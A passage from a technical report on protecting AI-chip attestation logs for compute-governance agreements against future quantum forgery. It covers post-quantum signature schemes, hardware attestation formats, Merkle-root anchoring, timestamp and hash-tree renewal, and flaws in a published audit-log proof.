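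For live authentication, it is enough to stop accepting elliptic-curve signatures before the first suitable quantum computer runs. When a browser connects to a website, it checks the site's signature within a fraction of a second and then no longer needs it. If every browser makes this change in time, no earlier connection is affected. The same holds for a chip that proves its identity before it joins a cluster.

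If a tribunal examines an undated record years later, a forger needs a quantum computer only shortly before the hearing. For example, a signature from June 2026 might not be checked until 2036, so a machine available by then would be soon enough to forge it.

If a dispute can run until thirteen years after the event, a signature from 2026 has to remain convincing until 2039. If the operator keeps using elliptic curves until the end of 2031, as the US order would allow, its last vulnerable signatures have to last until 2044, or until 2048 if it waits until the end of 2035. The survey's ten-year horizon ended in 2034, so even a pessimistic reading of it gives little indication of whether a forger will have a quantum computer capable of forging these signatures by those later dates.

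The parties can still protect a genuine old record by having others timestamp it again, though this kind of late repair is impossible for an encrypted message that a spy has already copied. New records can carry post-quantum signatures from the start. Both steps must come before the first quantum computer able to forge the old signatures, which may arrive long before any hearing and without an announcement.

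The parties could avoid arguing about when that was by agreeing on a cut-off date in advance. For example, they might decide that from 2030 no elliptic-curve or RSA signature proves a record's origin unless the inspectorate or another witness already held a hash of the record and its signature by then. An early cut-off would exclude some genuine records that nobody had protected in time, but a late one would admit forgeries if a state had secretly built a capable quantum computer. The operator could exploit that possibility even if no state had built one. The early date seems much safer, since hashes are so easy to hand over.

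### Why hashes suffer far less

Shor's algorithm relies on a repeating pattern in elliptic-curve and RSA keys. Hash functions have no known pattern of this kind, so a quantum computer has to search for a suitable input. Its best general method is Grover's algorithm, which reduces a search through *N* possibilities to about √*N* steps. Finding a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash would take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>256</sup>. Even at one step per microsecond, far faster than any of the machines above could compute SHA-256, the search would last about 10<sup>25</sup> years. Splitting it among a trillion machines would make it only a million times faster.

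A quantum algorithm could in theory find a SHA-256 collision in about 2<sup>85</sup> steps, compared with 2<sup>128</sup> for an ordinary computer. But it would need a quantum-readable memory holding about 2<sup>85</sup> hashes, so the attack is not a realistic threat. An operator that wanted a larger safety margin could use a 384-bit or 512-bit hash with very little extra computation or storage.

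Official guidance reflects this difference. According to MeriTalk, NIST does not require agencies to replace all their cryptography, and it expects approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers to meet at least the lowest of its five post-quantum levels. Symmetric methods do not use a public and private key pair, and NIST counts hash functions among them. Babbush and colleagues also consider Bitcoin mining, which depends on hashing, safe from Grover's algorithm, but they expect quantum computers to break Bitcoin's signatures.

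The roots that the inspectorate received in 2026 would therefore keep their value, as long as it can show, without relying on an old signature, when it received them. They would also protect any chip signatures that the log hashed with the records, because nobody is known to have had a quantum computer that could forge those signatures in June 2026.

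## Post-quantum signatures for attestation records: sizes, speeds and hardware

A root that the inspectorate has held since June 2026 can show when a record existed, but only a signature from chip 48,213 can show that this chip produced it. Records from later years will need signatures that a quantum computer can't forge.

### ML-DSA and lattices

The general-purpose replacement for elliptic-curve signatures is ML-DSA, one of NIST's first post-quantum standards. It rests on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem is easiest to see as a set of equations:

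t = As + e

Here A is a public table of numbers, s is the secret, and e is a small random error in each equation. The public key consists of A and t. Anyone could find s with school algebra if the equations were exact, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when they contain these errors, even with a quantum computer. A chip signs a record as follows.

1. It picks random numbers y and computes w = Ay.
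2. It hashes the record together with a rounded version of w, which gives a challenge, c.
3. It computes z = y + cs.
4. If z would reveal something about s, the chip discards it and starts again. ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, needs about four attempts on average.
5. It outputs z, c and a short hint that helps with the rounding.

The inspectorate computes Az − ct, which equals w − ce. Because c and e contain only small numbers, w − ce rounds to the same value as w, and hashing that rounded value with the record gives c again. A forger who doesn't know s can't find a z that is small enough to pass.

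D'Onghia and Lioy (2026) warn in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* that ML-DSA is susceptible to side-channel attacks and needs careful protection against them. An operator is well placed to carry out such attacks on its own chips.

### Signatures built only from hashes

LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA rely only on hash functions. Their basic component is a key that can safely sign just one message. To sign a single byte, which has a value from 0 to 255, the signer takes a secret random number and hashes it 255 times. The final result is the public key. If the byte is 200, the signer reveals the result after 200 hashes. The inspectorate hashes it 55 more times and checks that the result matches the public key.

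A forger could change a signed byte from 200 to 201 by hashing once more, so the signer also signs a checksum that falls whenever a byte rises. The forger would then have to reverse a hash to sign the lower checksum. Signing a record's 32-byte hash this way takes 34 chains, two of them for the checksum.

LMS and XMSS join many one-time keys in a Merkle tree and use its root as the public key. The signer fixes the tree's size at the start. A chip signing one record a minute would use up a tree of about a million keys in just under two years. A tree of 33.6 million keys would last 64 years, but creating it would take about 290 billion hashes, or more than three days at a million hashes a second. Layered trees can spread out this work.

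SLH-DSA uses a collection of trees so large that the signer can pick a position for each record without tracking which ones it has used. The lowest layer stays secure if a few positions repeat, but the design makes signatures much longer.

### Reused one-time keys

LMS and XMSS are called stateful because the signer must keep track of which one-time keys it has used. If a chip signs two records with the same key, and the first byte of the hash is 200 for one and 30 for the other, a forger can produce every value from 30 upwards in that byte's chain. In each of the other chains, including those for the checksum, the forger can likewise produce every value from the lower of the two upwards. The forger can then reword a false record until signing its hash requires only these values. With one chain per byte, an ordinary computer could probably find such a wording within minutes.

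A signer can accidentally reuse a key if it loses power after signing but before saving its counter, or if an engineer restores a signing server from a backup. The signer can prevent the first accident by saving the new counter before it releases the signature, so that a power failure only wastes a key. D'Onghia and Lioy suggest keeping the counter in a protected part of the processor.

Key reuse might also be deliberate. A guilty operator could make a chip sign twice with one key, hide the second signature, and reveal it in 2036 to argue that anyone could have forged the incriminating record. With a single tree, this would cast doubt only on records signed with that key, and even then not on those that the inspectorate could match to a root from before the second signature became known. An agreement could also require each chip to use its keys in the order of its record numbers, and treat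 any reuse as a breach.

Firmware signing avoids most of this trouble because the chipmaker signs each version once and keeps the counter itself, and the chips only check the signature. D'Onghia and Lioy therefore prefer hash-based signatures for firmware. The US National Security Agency has made firmware signatures a priority for replacement.

### Size and speed

D'Onghia and Lioy give the key and signature sizes for most of the new schemes. The times below are rough figures for one processor core at about 3 GHz. They come from the designers' own benchmarks for the new schemes and from common software for ECDSA. The small processors inside AI hardware would be slower unless they have special circuits.

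| Scheme | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes | Time to sign | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | 1 ms or less | 1 ms or less |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 0.2 ms | 0.1 ms |
| FN-DSA-1024 | 1,793 | 1,280 | 0.3 ms | 0.1 ms |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 340 ms | 0.7 ms |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 64 | 49,856 | 36 ms | 1.2 ms |
| LMS and XMSS | 32–64 | About 2,500–12,000 | Depends on how much of the tree the signer stores | About 1 ms |

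ML-DSA is at least as fast as the elliptic-curve signatures it would replace, so its main cost is space.

FN-DSA is another lattice scheme, with much shorter signatures. D'Onghia and Lioy cite a test on attestation reports in which it signed and verified them more efficiently than ECDSA or a smaller version of ML-DSA. But it needs precise floating-point arithmetic, which many small security processors lack. Judging from NIST's regularly updated list of its publications, *Post-Quantum Cryptography PQC* (2017), FN-DSA also had no final standard by August 2026.

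### What signs attestation reports today

Hardware available to data centres in 2026 still relies largely on elliptic curves. AMD's SEV-SNP reports carry an ECDSA P-384 signature, according to Asad and colleagues. The signature covers the first 672 bytes of the report, and AMD's format reserves 144 bytes for the signature's two numbers. An ML-DSA-87 signature would not fit in that space, since it is nearly seven times as long as the signed data, so AMD would have to change the format as well as the algorithm. Intel's published format for TDX, its equivalent of SEV-SNP, uses ECDSA P-256.

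*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes an identity key on a 384-bit curve in each chip, which certifies a separate attestation key that signs the reports. The paper doesn't name the attestation key's algorithm, but a forger with a quantum computer wouldn't need to break it, because they could recover the identity key and use it to certify an attestation key of their own.

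The details are less clear for newer chips. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) leaves specific algorithms out of scope. For network devices, NVIDIA (2025) specifies SHA-384 and the curve P-384 over version 1.1 of SPDM, a standard protocol for querying a device's identity and firmware. Version 5.0 of NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, from March 2026, still uses SPDM 1.1 and covers the NVLink6 switch, part of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin racks. SPDM 1.1 doesn't support post-quantum signatures, so at least part of such a rack can't provide them through this protocol.

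| Hardware or standard | Signatures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AMD processors with SEV-SNP | ECDSA P-384 | Shipped |
| Intel processors with TDX | ECDSA P-256 | Shipped |
| NVIDIA H100 | Identity key on a 384-bit curve | Shipped |
| NVIDIA network devices using SPDM 1.1 | ECDSA P-384 | Shipped |
| NVIDIA Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs | Unclear | Shipped |
| Caliptra 2 | ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA P-384 | Published design, which chipmakers have to build in |
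| SPDM 1.4 | ML-DSA and SLH-DSA allowed | Published standard, which devices have to adopt |
| Newer revision of TPM 2.0 | ML-DSA allowed | Specification, which chips have to adopt |

Caliptra is an open design for a security component inside larger chips, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A TPM is a small security chip that many computers use for attestation. Either can provide post-quantum signatures only once the data centre buys hardware that includes post-quantum algorithms, with firmware that uses them to sign reports. An inspectorate should therefore ask for a sample report and check its signature before accepting a supplier's claim of post-quantum support.

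Chips also now sign much less often than the running example assumes. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. Even at one signature a minute, ML-DSA would use a tiny fraction of a processor's time, but SLH-DSA could be a burden on a small controller such as the ARM Cortex-A5 that AMD uses to sign its reports.

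### Why a fused key is hard to replace

NVIDIA burns the H100's private identity key into fuses during manufacture, keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. Nobody can rewrite the fuses. New firmware could in principle add an ML-DSA key, if the chip has enough memory and a suitable secret to derive the key from. The firmware must not derive the new key from the identity key alone, because a forger who recovered the identity key with a quantum computer could then derive the new key too.

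The harder problem is proving that the new key belongs to that chip. NVIDIA could certify the identity key at the factory because it physically had the chip. Years later, the chip can authenticate a new key only by signing it with the old one, and that signature is convincing only if it is made before anyone can forge it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared hardware designs, points out a further gap in SPDM 1.3. A device requesting a certificate for a new key signs the request only with that key, so the request proves that somebody holds the key but not that the key is inside a genuine chip.

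AMD may be in a better position to adopt ML-DSA. Its chips derive their signing keys from fused secrets and the firmware version, and AMD already issues a new certificate when the firmware changes. The derivation is one-way, so recovering one signing key wouldn't reveal the fused secrets. AMD could perhaps derive ML-DSA keys from the same secrets and certify them without physical access to each chip, though it would need firmware that can do this safely. This wouldn't secure first-generation chips whose root secret researchers have extracted.

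Several older parts of the chain must change too. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, found five certificates between an H100's report and NVIDIA's root key. A forger can attack any signature in the chain, so all of them need new algorithms. Five ML-DSA-87 keys and signatures take up about 36 kilobytes, compared with about one kilobyte for P-384, but 36 kilobytes is still little to store once per chip. The code that checks firmware at start-up is another obstacle because it may be impossible to update. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains that its BlueField network processors start from code in read-only memory, which cannot be modified. If such code accepts only an old signature algorithm, a forger with a quantum computer could sign malicious firmware and the processor would run it.

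The ConnectX-9 network adapter allows a partial workaround for the factory certificate. NVIDIA stores that certificate in write-protected memory but lets customers add their own certificate chains in other slots. An inspectorate could certify keys in these slots while both sides watched. Network taps would be easier to adapt, because designers haven't finished them and can include post-quantum keys from the start.

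### One signature for many records

The 100,000 chips in the running example produce about 5.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> records in ten years. The storage needed for their signatures depends mostly on how many records share each signature.

| What the signature covers | Scheme | Ten years of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Each record | ECDSA P-384 | 50 terabytes |
| Each record | FN-DSA-1024 | 673 terabytes |
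| Each record | ML-DSA-87 | 2.4 petabytes |
| Each record | SLH-DSA-256s | 15.7 petabytes |
| One chip's records for an hour | ML-DSA-87 | 41 terabytes |
| The whole site's records for a minute | ML-DSA-87 | 24 gigabytes |
| The whole site's records for a minute | SLH-DSA-256s | 157 gigabytes |

Signing every record with ML-DSA-87 is affordable for a site of this size, but the signatures would take up more than four times as much space as the records. Storing three copies of the signatures alone would need about 365 disks of 20 terabytes each.

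Signing one Merkle root a minute for the whole site reduces signature storage from 2.4 petabytes to 24 gigabytes. Each record then needs an inclusion proof of 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, because a tree of 100,000 records has 17 levels. The operator doesn't have to store these proofs, because it can rebuild a minute's tree from about 100 megabytes of records in a fraction of a second.

The drawback is that the root's signer, rather than the chip, authenticates each record. If the operator controls the signing server, it can invent a record for a chip and include it in the tree. How much this matters depends on what the record shows. A record of a forbidden run signed by the operator is strong evidence, because the operator had no reason to invent it. If the signed record instead describes the run as a "climate model", it is an unverified claim by the operator.

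The best solution for chips already in service is to keep their elliptic-curve signatures, hash those signatures into a tree, and sign the tree's root with a post-quantum algorithm. This preserves the evidence of origin and adds 24 gigabytes to the existing 50 terabytes.

The parties can't rely on this solution once the operator might have its own quantum computer, because the operator could then forge a chip's signatures by the time the records are due. Chips bought in 2027 may still be running in 2032, so the parties would have to require post-quantum keys when the operator buys its hardware.

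A chip with such a key could build a small tree of its own records and sign one root an hour. The chip's own signature would then cover every record, with a proof of only six hashes linking each record to the root. The signatures would take up less space than today's do. But an operator could switch a chip off just before the hour and leave up to 59 records unsigned. Signing every five minutes would reduce the maximum to four records but increase the storage to about 490 terabytes.

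### One scheme or two

A hybrid signature combines signatures from an old and a new scheme on the same record. A forger has to break both schemes if the agreement requires both signatures to be valid, but only the weaker one if either signature is enough. The signed text should also state that there are two signatures, so that nobody can remove one and present the record as if it had only ever had the other.

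Adding an ECDSA P-384 signature to an ML-DSA-87 signature makes it only 2% longer. The combination protects against a newly discovered flaw in ML-DSA or a mistake in its software, as long as ECDSA remains unbroken. It also requires more code to check, two keys per chip and two sets of certificates, which seems worthwhile while the software is new. French and German cybersecurity agencies have also recommended combining lattice schemes such as ML-DSA with a classical signature, while accepting hash-based signatures on their own.

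A tribunal in 2045 may have to decide whether a record from 2032 is authentic. If quantum computers can forge elliptic-curve signatures by then, a signature that combines an elliptic-curve scheme with ML-DSA will be no stronger than ML-DSA alone. D'Onghia and Lioy note that researchers have studied lattice problems less than hash functions. Before HAWK, Rainbow also failed after years of expert review. In 2022, the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's main competition, in a weekend on a laptop. Neither failure is evidence that ML-DSA is weak, because Rainbow doesn't use lattices and HAWK relies on a different lattice problem.

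A hash-based signature is a better choice to pair with ML-DSA over such a long period. It also adds little risk, because the log already depends on a hash function. SLH-DSA signatures are too large to use on every record, but their size and speed hardly matter at one root a minute. Signing each root with both ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-256s would take about 181 gigabytes over ten years. Chips could use ML-DSA with ECDSA, and the root's signer could use ML-DSA with SLH-DSA. LMS would save the signer some space, but not enough to justify the risk of reusing a one-time key.

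In April 2026 NIST published a draft, SP 800-230, that would add versions of SLH-DSA for keys that make a limited number of signatures. The current versions must remain secure for up to 2<sup>64</sup> signatures per key, and a lower limit allows shorter signatures. NIST has discussed a limit of 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 16.8 million. A signer that signs one root a minute would make about 5.3 million signatures in ten years, so it could use one key for the whole period.

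In May 2026 NIST published IR 8610, its report on the second round of its competition for additional signature schemes. NIST began the competition partly to find schemes that don't depend on the same kind of lattices as ML-DSA. Chips could eventually use a winning scheme as a second post-quantum option, with shorter signatures than SLH-DSA's. The scheme would still need a final standard, tested software and new hardware, so operators can't rely on it to protect records they are making now.

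## Keeping old records credible by renewing their protection

Chip 48,213 signed its records of June 2026 with an elliptic-curve key, and nobody can go back and add a post-quantum signature from that month. The parties can still protect the records again with newer algorithms, a process called evidence renewal, as long as they do so before anyone can forge the old signatures. Archives needed evidence renewal before quantum computers were a concern, because some have to keep signed data for 30 years or more, and algorithms weaken and certificates expire in that time.

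### Two kinds of renewal

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), which the IETF published as RFC 4998, sets out a standard procedure for renewal. An evidence record is a collection of proofs that a file existed at a certain time. It starts with a timestamp on the root of a Merkle tree, like the hourly tokens in the running example, and each renewal adds another timestamp.

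Timestamp renewal deals with a weakening signature algorithm or an expiring certificate at the timestamp authority. The archive hashes the old token, without opening the records, and gets a new token for that hash, signed with a newer algorithm. It can first combine many old tokens in one hash tree so that a single new token renews them all. Ten years of hourly tokens, 87,600 in total, would each need a proof of at most 17 hashes.

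Hash-tree renewal deals with a weakening hash function, and it needs the original data. A new token on top of the old one would not help, because the old hash function would still be the only link between the record and its first token. An attacker who could find a second file with the same hash could swap the record and leave every token untouched. The archive therefore takes a new hash function H and hashes both the record, d, and all the evidence collected so far, a:

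h′ = H(H(d) ‖ H(a))

It builds a new tree from these values and has the root timestamped. From then on, a false record would have to match under both the old hash function and the new one.

One processor core hashing a gigabyte a second could rehash a year's activity records in about 15 hours. The year's weight snapshots would take 422 days on one core, or about four days on 100 cores. An inspectorate that holds only hashes and tokens can do every timestamp renewal by itself, but it can't do a hash-tree renewal without the operator's data. Any record the operator has lost or deleted still depends on the old hash function.

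A neutral depository holding encrypted copies could rehash them without learning their contents, but Gondrom and colleagues warn that the evidence would then cover only the encrypted version. The depository couldn't switch to a stronger cipher later without losing the proof, and an operator might find a different key that decrypts the same file to something else. The parties would need an encryption method that prevents this, and they would need to archive whatever is required to show that the encrypted file corresponds to one particular original.

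Software for both kinds of renewal already exists. Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptographic library, can generate the timestamp requests for either.

### Renewing before the break

Suppose an archive obtains tokens at times t<sub>0</sub>, t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>n</sub>, and token i becomes forgeable at time b<sub>i</sub>. The chain proves the original date at a hearing at time T only if

t<sub>i+1</sub> < b<sub>i</sub> for every i from 0 to n − 1, and T < b<sub>n</sub>.

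Each token must still be secure when the next one is made, and the last must be secure at the hearing. The same applies to each hash function. *MoPS* (2017), a modular scheme for protecting stored documents, uses "validity period" for the time during which a key, signature or hash is secure. If the archive fails to renew before one of these periods ends, the later tokens prove only that the record existed by the next renewal, and by then a forger could already have made it.

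The archive may not learn b<sub>i</sub> until long afterwards, for example if a state has a secret quantum computer. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least two evidence records for the same data, using different hash functions and authorities that use different signature algorithms.

Renewal also gives the parties more time. In its draft transition plan, NIST cites Mosca's theorem, a rule for encrypted data. If the data must stay secret for X years and replacing the encryption takes Y years, the owner has to start before X + Y exceeds Z, the number of years until a suitable quantum computer exists. A 2026 signature that must convince a tribunal by itself for ten years fails this test if the computer arrives in seven, even if replacement takes no time. If someone renews the record's protection, X no longer matters, and they only have to finish the renewal within the seven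 years.

In *On the Security of Long-lived Archiving Systems*, Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann proved the RFC 4998 scheme secure in a model that Canetti and colleagues had devised for an older and much less efficient archiving service. They later found shortcomings in the existing models and proposed a new one in *A Security Analysis of Techniques for Long-Term Integrity Protection*.

Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann (2017), in *Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions*, studied a scheme based on the linked timestamps of Bayer and colleagues. They found that its security level falls with the cube of time, and they advise users to allow for the loss. If that means an attacker's chance of success can grow a thousandfold when the system runs ten times as long, the loss is about ten bits, which a sound 256-bit hash can tolerate. Proofs like these can show that an archive preserves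 its evidence if it renews its protection on time, but not that anyone will do so or that the first entry was honest.

### Three histories of one record

For example, chip 48,213 made a record at 14:07 on 3 June 2026, with weights hash 9c41, and signed it with ECDSA. An authority in the operator's own country issued an ECDSA-signed token for the hourly root. In this example, someone can forge any ECDSA signature from 2033 onward, and the dispute comes in October 2036.

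| Year | Renewed | Never renewed | Altered, then renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Chip signs, authority issues token | Chip signs, authority issues token | Chip signs, authority issues token |
| 2028 | | | Operator writes a false record and gets a false token dated 2026 |
| 2029 | New post-quantum token covers the old token | | New post-quantum token covers the false token |
| 2033 | ECDSA broken | ECDSA broken | ECDSA broken |
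| 2036 | All checks pass, and the date is right | All checks pass but prove little | All checks pass, and the date is wrong |

If the archive renews the record in 2029, the tribunal can verify it in 2036 by working backwards. The post-quantum signature from 2029 is still secure, so the 2026 token existed by 2029. Nobody could forge ECDSA in 2029, so the token is genuine, and the record and its chip signature existed in June 2026. The archive should put the chip's certificate and the revocation lists in the same tree, because otherwise the operator could argue in 2036 that someone had forged the certificate.

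If nobody renews the record's protection, the signature and token will still pass every check in 2036, but a forger could have made both after 2033. The accuser could have fabricated the record, and a guilty operator can claim that the accuser did. Renewing in 2034 would not help, because the new token would show only that the record existed in 2034, when it could already have been forged.

The operator can also use renewal to make a false record look credible. Suppose that in 2028 it changes "training" to "climate model", replaces the weights hash, sets the chip's clock back and has the chip sign the record again. The domestic authority, under orders from its government, issues a token backdated to June 2026. In 2029 the operator sends this token to a reputable foreign authority, which timestamps it honestly. The chain meets the condition above at every link. But the 2029 token proves only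 that the false record existed by 2029, and the domestic authority's token is still the only evidence that it dates from 2026. Requiring a second token from a rival state in 2026 would have blocked this version of the fraud.

### What a hash held since 2026 settles

The simplest remedy is for the inspectorate to receive the root for 15:00 on 3 June 2026 within the hour, check it and record when it arrived. The inspectorate should check that the root is consistent with the previous one. It should also have the operator open a random sample of the records underneath, so that it can verify their chip signatures while ECDSA is still secure. In 2036 the false "climate model" record doesn't lead to this root. Checking the record against the root involves no signature, so the check still works even though ECDSA was broken in 2033.

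But without the original record, the inspectorate can show only that the operator has produced something different from what it committed to in 2026. To show that the missing record described a forbidden run, the inspectorate would need a copy, such as a sealed snapshot or a file from a former employee.

A match also would not prove that the record was true when the chip made it, that the key had stayed inside the chip, or that the log covered every chip.

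Besides relying on witnesses' copies, the two sides could use signed paper records to show other states that the inspectorate's list dates from 2026. They would meet once a year, hash the year's 8,760 roots into a single value, and sign a sheet of paper with its 64 digits. Each side would keep an original. A quantum computer can't alter the paper, although someone might try to forge the signatures.

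### Kao's patterns for migrating an audit log

*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) applies renewal to logs of AI use. Kao works for Codebat Technologies, whose platform keeps audit trails for AI in medicine, drug development and finance. Each AI job produces a record containing a signature and eight hashes, which cover the model, code, input and output, among other things. A record takes up 320 bytes with today's signatures. Kao worries that an attacker could copy such logs now and forge entries once a quantum computer exists, and he describes three ways to prepare.

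| Pattern | What the operator does | What the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid signatures | Signs each new record with an old and a post-quantum algorithm | The same things as in the existing system |
| Re-signing | Hashes each old record again and signs it with a post-quantum key | That the re-signing was honest and the log unaltered beforehand |
| Merkle anchoring | Builds a tree over a batch of old records and signs the root | That whoever built the tree did so honestly |

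Hybrid signatures don't protect records that already exist. Re-signing and anchoring do, but both assume that the records haven't already been altered, which is what a compute dispute is about. An operator that altered its log in 2028 and re-signed it in 2029 would have a valid post-quantum signature on every false record.

Re-signing and anchoring as Kao describes them also lack a timestamp from an outside authority. Whoever holds the re-signing key could use it in 2034 to sign records forged that year, and the signature would not reveal the forgery. An agreement that uses either method should add such a timestamp, as RFC 4998 requires, and a comparison with roots that someone else received at the time.

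Re-signing old records takes little computing time. Kao estimates that re-signing ten million records with ML-DSA-65, a medium-strength version of ML-DSA, would take about 2,000 seconds on one processor core, or under three minutes on 16. He divided the number of records by a published speed of roughly 5,000 signatures a second and did not time an actual migration. The estimate leaves out reading the records and checking their old signatures. The checking would add about 14 minutes at the 12,000 checks a second in his table. Kao calls his figures illustrative, and outsiders can't repeat the company's measurements because it has not released the code, citing pending patents.

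At the same speed, a single core would take about 122 days to re-sign each of the 52.6 billion records that the running example produces in a year, and the signatures would fill 174 terabytes, more than three times the size of the records. With Kao's example batch of 4,096 records, anchoring would need only 12.8 million signatures, which would take about 43 minutes to produce and fill 42 gigabytes. Anchoring is clearly the better choice for this site, although the operator would still have to read and hash all 53 terabytes of records.

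### What Kao's theorems prove

Kao also offers three proofs that records in his format resist a quantum attacker who tries to forge a record, use one record for two different events, or show two versions of a log. The attacker in these proofs doesn't have the signing key, which stays in protected hardware, but may ask the system to sign any event. A record made this way never counts as a forgery, even if the event is invented. The proofs therefore cover attacks on an operator by outsiders, but they don't cover an operator that feeds its own logger false descriptions.

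Kao's theorem on split views, which he calls non-equivocation, is narrower than its name suggests. His log is a hash chain, and he counts an attack as successful only if it produces two different logs that end in the same link. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an ordinary split view, in which a domestic regulator and the inspectorate receive logs with different last links. It helps only if the two compare their last links. Kao says that auditors do this, but the format doesn't require it.

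The proof also has a gap when the two logs differ in length. Kao argues that two different logs with the same last link would reveal a collision in the hash function. Suppose that one log has three records, the other has five, and both end in the same link. If the hash inputs are compared backwards from that link, either some pair differs, which is a collision, or the short log's records 1, 2 and 3 match the long log's records 3, 4 and 5. In the second case, the long log's link after record 2 must equal the short log's starting value, a string of 256 zeros. Somebody has then found an input whose hash is all zeros, rather than a collision, and could delete the long log's first two records without changing its last link.

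Collision resistance alone doesn't rule this out, since one can construct a collision-resistant function with a known input that hashes to zero. The proof must also assume that nobody can find such an input. That assumption is very reasonable for SHA-256, and auditors don't need it if they compare the number of records as well as the last link. This flaw in the proof doesn't lead to a practical attack.

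The theorem on forgery has a smaller problem. Kao assumes a signature scheme in which nobody can sign a new message without the key, but one step of the proof also requires strong unforgeability, which means that nobody can make a second valid signature for a message that already has one. ML-DSA is designed to have this property. Basic ECDSA lacks it because anyone can turn one valid signature into another by changing the sign of a number. The altered record would have the same content but a different hash, so it would no longer match the log.

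### "Legacy use" of old signatures

When NIST disallows an algorithm for making signatures, people may still use it to verify old ones. Barker and Roginsky (2024) call this "legacy use" in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a NIST draft also known as SP 800-131A Revision 3. But software should by default treat the signed data as no more trustworthy than unsigned data, and should usually show a warning if it relies on the signature at all.

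Barker and Roginsky allow a possible exception when other evidence, such as log files, gives assurance that nobody altered the signature before the algorithm's status changed. The remaining risk then depends on how well the logs were protected. This closely matches the situation of the compute archive, where a chip signature under a root from 2026 could qualify, but one that first appears in 2036 could not.

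NIST's transition plan disallows elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. If the draft's rule applies to them, verifying them would become legacy use in 2036, the year of the October hearing. That change of status is a poor cut-off for a tribunal because ECDSA fails in 2033 in the three histories above. A log entry from 2034 would predate the change but give no protection against forgery. The parties need their own, earlier date, and they can't take it from NIST's guidance on digital signature timeliness, which NIST (2025) has withdrawn.

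### Who runs and pays for renewal

RFC 4998 leaves it to the archive provider or the data owner to watch for weakening algorithms. In a compute agreement, the owner is the operator, and a guilty operator benefits if the protection of an incriminating record lapses. The inspectorate should therefore renew the timestamps itself, and a neutral body should do the same for its own copies so that neither depends on the other.

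Timestamps can be renewed without revealing anything about the data. *ELSA* (2018) describes a storage system for large datasets in which a separate evidence service holds only commitments to the data and regularly renews their timestamps. The commitments would not reveal the data even to someone with unlimited computing power. An inspectorate could run such a service for an operator worried about exposing its secrets.

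Rehashing the data is harder to organise because it needs the operator's cooperation, perhaps at a time when relations are bad. The parties can make it much less urgent by hashing every record with two unrelated functions from the start, for example SHA-256 and SHA3-256. The second set of hourly roots adds only 280 kilobytes a year. If one function fails in 2034, the inspectorate still has the other function's roots dating from 2026 and doesn't have to ask the operator for anything.

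Hashing and timestamping cost little compared with the staff needed to follow the research, decide when to renew, audit the timestamping authorities, and maintain software that can read formats from 2026. The operator should pay, since it chose to run the hardware, and it should pay in advance because a company that stopped training models in 2030 might no longer exist in 2036. Many countries require the owners of nuclear plants to set aside money for dismantling them while the plants are still earning. A compute agreement could similarly collect a fee per chip.

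A timestamp authority may also close. Its old tokens remain usable if the archive has kept the certificates and revocation lists, and any other authority can renew the tokens. However, someone could later obtain the closed authority's signing key, so the archive should renew every token before the closure. Witnesses should also watch the authority destroy the key, though they can't rule out a hidden copy.

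Linked timestamps have a similar weakness because they depend on published values that someone must be able to find decades later. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* describes a design in which timestamps stay valid after the service that issued them goes out of business, and treats finding the right published values as a timestamping problem in its own right.

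If the agreement lapses in 2031, nobody has a duty to renew anything unless the text says otherwise. The agreement should say that the duties to keep and renew records continue until the records can no longer be disputed, even if that takes thirteen years. A state that has withdrawn may ignore the clause, but it can't undo a final exchange of hashes. The hourly roots for five years take up 1.4 megabytes per site, so every party and several outsiders could keep a complete list. Neutral bodies could then go on renewing the tokens. The records themselves would still be on the operator's disks, and the operator could delete them.
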